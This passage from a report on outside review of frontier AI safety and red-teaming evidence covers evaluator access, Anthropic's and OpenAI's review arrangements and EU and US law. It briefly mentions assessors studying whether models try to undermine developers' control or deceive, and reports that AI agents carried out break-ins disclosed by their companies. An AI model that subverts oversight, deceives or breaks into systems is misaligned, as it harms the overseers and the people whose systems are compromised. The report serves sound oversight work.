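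| Government institutes | Usually the institute and the developer, by agreement | Taxpayers | The developer, by declining to share a model; a government, by discouraging access or keeping results secret |
| Rival developers | The two companies | Usually each company for its own work | Either company, under the terms of their agreement |
| Independent researchers | The researchers themselves | Employers, grants or bounties | The developer, by closing accounts, threatening legal action or attaching secrecy terms to a bounty |

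Reviewers with more access tend to have less independence. A contractor may be allowed to see everything but publish nothing, while an independent researcher can publish but may have only an ordinary customer's account. Contractors also have a reason to please the company that pays them. A non-profit with other funding has less reason to do so, but it may still soften a finding if it fears losing access to the next model.

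In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations called on every leading developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The minimum standard they proposed, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would give evaluators the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' sensitive data. No developer would be allowed to own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. Evaluators would also be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their disagreements with its staff or with one another.

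This standard is much more demanding than the Frontier Model Forum's principle of minimum information. Some signatories lead evaluation groups that would gain work and influence if companies adopted it, while the forum's members would have to give up information. Reviewers may need broad access because they cannot always know in advance which document or conversation will matter, but each additional person with access to a company's secrets could leak them.

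Both bodies see funding as an unsolved problem. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's unfinished work, and the letter calls for funding that would continue even after an unflattering report.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each determine that the public version omits that much.

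Because of the first condition, the rule can miss red-teaming evidence. Even if Anthropic removed most of its evidence about biological weapons from the public report, the rule would apply only if a model also crossed the threshold for AI research.

According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.2 of the policy, from 29 April 2026, entitled the trust to regular briefings and gave it the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The company's executives can therefore no longer choose a lenient reviewer on their own. However, a review that the trust requests may be private, and the public would then not learn its findings.

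Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. The same rules apply to their managers. Anthropic also says that reviewers' revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earns 80 per cent of its income from AI companies. The open letter, by contrast, would rule out any significant other business with the developer under review.

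The reviewers see almost the whole report. Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It may not remove material just to reduce the risk of a leak. The reviewers then publish their view of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They may also criticize Anthropic's conduct during the review, but they may not reveal confidential information.

Two features limit what such a review can establish about a red-team exercise. Anthropic promises the reviewers its report and expects to spend some time answering their questions, but does not promise them a model to attack or the testers' logs. The review may also come after the decision, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of that submission and asks for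 public comments within 30 days. It hopes to complete reviews earlier in future and calls the present arrangement an experiment.

Outsiders have since reviewed parts of Anthropic's evidence, including the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. In November METR published an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up its own research, which added to public concern about the pace of development. Anthropic's list of changes includes the trust's new power but no instance of the trust using it.

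### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organizations. It also set out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

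The planned work covers less than what was promised. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or over later models. The staff will examine training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

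Both projects could strengthen a safety case. But if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss most deception, a good score on those tests would become much weaker evidence. Each project covers only the areas its assessors agreed to study, so they could miss a serious problem outside those areas.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

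These restrictions could be serious for a review of red teaming. A log records what testers tried, but an employee might know that the team had wanted another month or that a manager had changed the pass mark. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

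Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting a different commitment, made under an agreement with the White House. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said that OpenAI narrowed the project in ways that might prevent a definite answer.

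Readers know about these limits partly because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions under which it works. That right is valuable even when access is poor, because if Apollo finds no sign of subversion, readers can judge whether it could have found any.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is part of the recent background to the argument over talking to staff. The company confirmed the dismissals on 9 October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

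OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

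The public evidence does not settle which account is right. An employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still disclose something the company may legitimately protect, but a company can also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people whose disclosures embarrass it. Distinguishing between the two would require seeing the messages and the policy.

The dismissals may affect later reviews whichever account is true. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their departure had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI announced its pilot five weeks later, with METR among the assessors. Its list of approved contacts may make evaluators dependent on the people the company chooses, but it could also protect the employees on the list, who know they have permission to talk.

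Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem. In it, the company promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, to let them report anonymously, and to forbid non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises do not permit employees to share confidential test results with an outside evaluator.

### The UK institute's loss of access

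Government testers do not depend on developers for funding, but a developer can still refuse them access to a model, and another government may ask it to refuse. Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (9 September 2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future.

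Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before American companies shared the models with partners.

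That reason has some merit, since a model good at finding software flaws could endanger computers that haven't been patched yet. But a delay can make a second review much less useful. If the US tests end on the day of release, the UK institute can only test a product that is already in public use.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had regained early access to at least one of Anthropic's models by November. The episode still shows a weakness in any safety case that relies on government testing, because the developer cannot promise that the same testers will examine the next model.

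### Testing by a rival

Few other reviewers can match a rival developer's skills and computing power. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the findings. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two had come close to agreeing on further testing. They do not appear to have announced a deal by early December.

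A rival developer has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, so its test is more convincing when it finds none. It also has reasons to exaggerate the faults it finds, or to be lenient with a company that will soon test it in return. Neither company is likely to show the other its unreleased models and the full design of its safeguards. Testing by rivals therefore seems best suited to attacks on finished products, with someone independent confirming the results.

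### What the law requires

All the arrangements so far depend on a developer's consent. The law in the European Union goes furthest towards replacing it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

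The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

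After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer selects the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It sends a full report on the model to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The public may therefore learn much less about a red-team exercise than the regulator.

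The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), it can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts and demand technical access, so it could have a new red team repeat a developer's exercise. It can do this when the company's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU.

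In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have the least power during development, when outside reviewers also usually have the least access.

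California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The law does not specifically require red teaming, and no state body may demand a model for testing.

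The law still makes a developer's own promises enforceable. If a company writes in its framework that outside experts will attack every new model, and then skips that testing, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promises to use outside testers only "where appropriate" runs much less risk of a penalty, so the law may encourage vague wording.

California also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. This protection does not cover reports to a non-profit evaluator such as METR, so an employee who makes one would have to rely on the company's permission or on some other law.

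New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, creates similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, but the law, like California's, relies on disclosure rather than official testing.

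| Law | Does it require red teaming? | Does it require disclosure? | Can an authority repeat the exercise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, and outside evaluation with some exceptions | In full to the AI Office; to the public in summary where necessary | Yes, under certain conditions |
| California | No, unless the company's own framework promises it | Summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | No |
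| New York, from 2027 | No, unless the company's own framework promises it | Broadly the same as California | No |

The US government's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The reports should reveal some failures that testing missed, but a duty to report incidents does not oblige anyone to look for weaknesses beforehand.

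Audits may become compulsory. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, is that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, if a law accepted any auditor's certificate without setting a standard for access, a company could choose the auditor that asked for the least access.

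### Reviewing evidence that cannot be published

Developers have good reasons to keep some red-team results secret. A working jailbreak lets readers misuse the model, and the answers it produced may contain dangerous instructions. Even a description of an unfixed weakness can help attackers.

Juniper's company could still report that two of 20 specialists got ten requests fulfilled, after 60 and 110 hours, and that it repaired both weaknesses within a week. Readers could then check a claim about attack effort without learning how to attack. The disclosure would carry some risk, because would-be attackers would learn that success is possible. If the company also named the subject in which the safeguards were weakest, attackers would know where to begin.

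Readers can judge a redacted report better if they know what kind of information is missing. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its Risk Reports and to try to give a brief reason. California requires companies to describe and justify their redactions as far as their security allows, and to keep the original text for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions if something goes wrong.

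Secure access lets a reviewer examine evidence withheld from the public. OpenAI's embedded assessors work on its premises in a protected environment, which reduces the risk that a dangerous model or an unfixed weakness will leak. The public still cannot check the reviewer's work and has to trust the reviewer more, so conflicts of interest that would matter little in a review of public data become serious.

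Unrepaired weaknesses justify delaying publication, but not indefinitely. Without a deadline, a company that repairs a weakness slowly could keep it secret for longer. The open letter would allow only a time-limited process for removing sensitive details. Under the EU's code, a developer can normally delay publication by independent evaluators for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of their findings. The delay may be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would significantly increase the risk.

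Testers who work without the developer's invitation may have to break the product's terms of use to find a jailbreak, and the developer could respond by closing their accounts or suing them. Malicious attackers take that risk anyway, so the threat mostly deters people who would have reported what they found.

The code forbids signatories to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for similar protection for evaluators inside companies, including from retaliatory lawsuits. A researcher who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account, without evaluator status, may still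 depend on the developer's goodwill.
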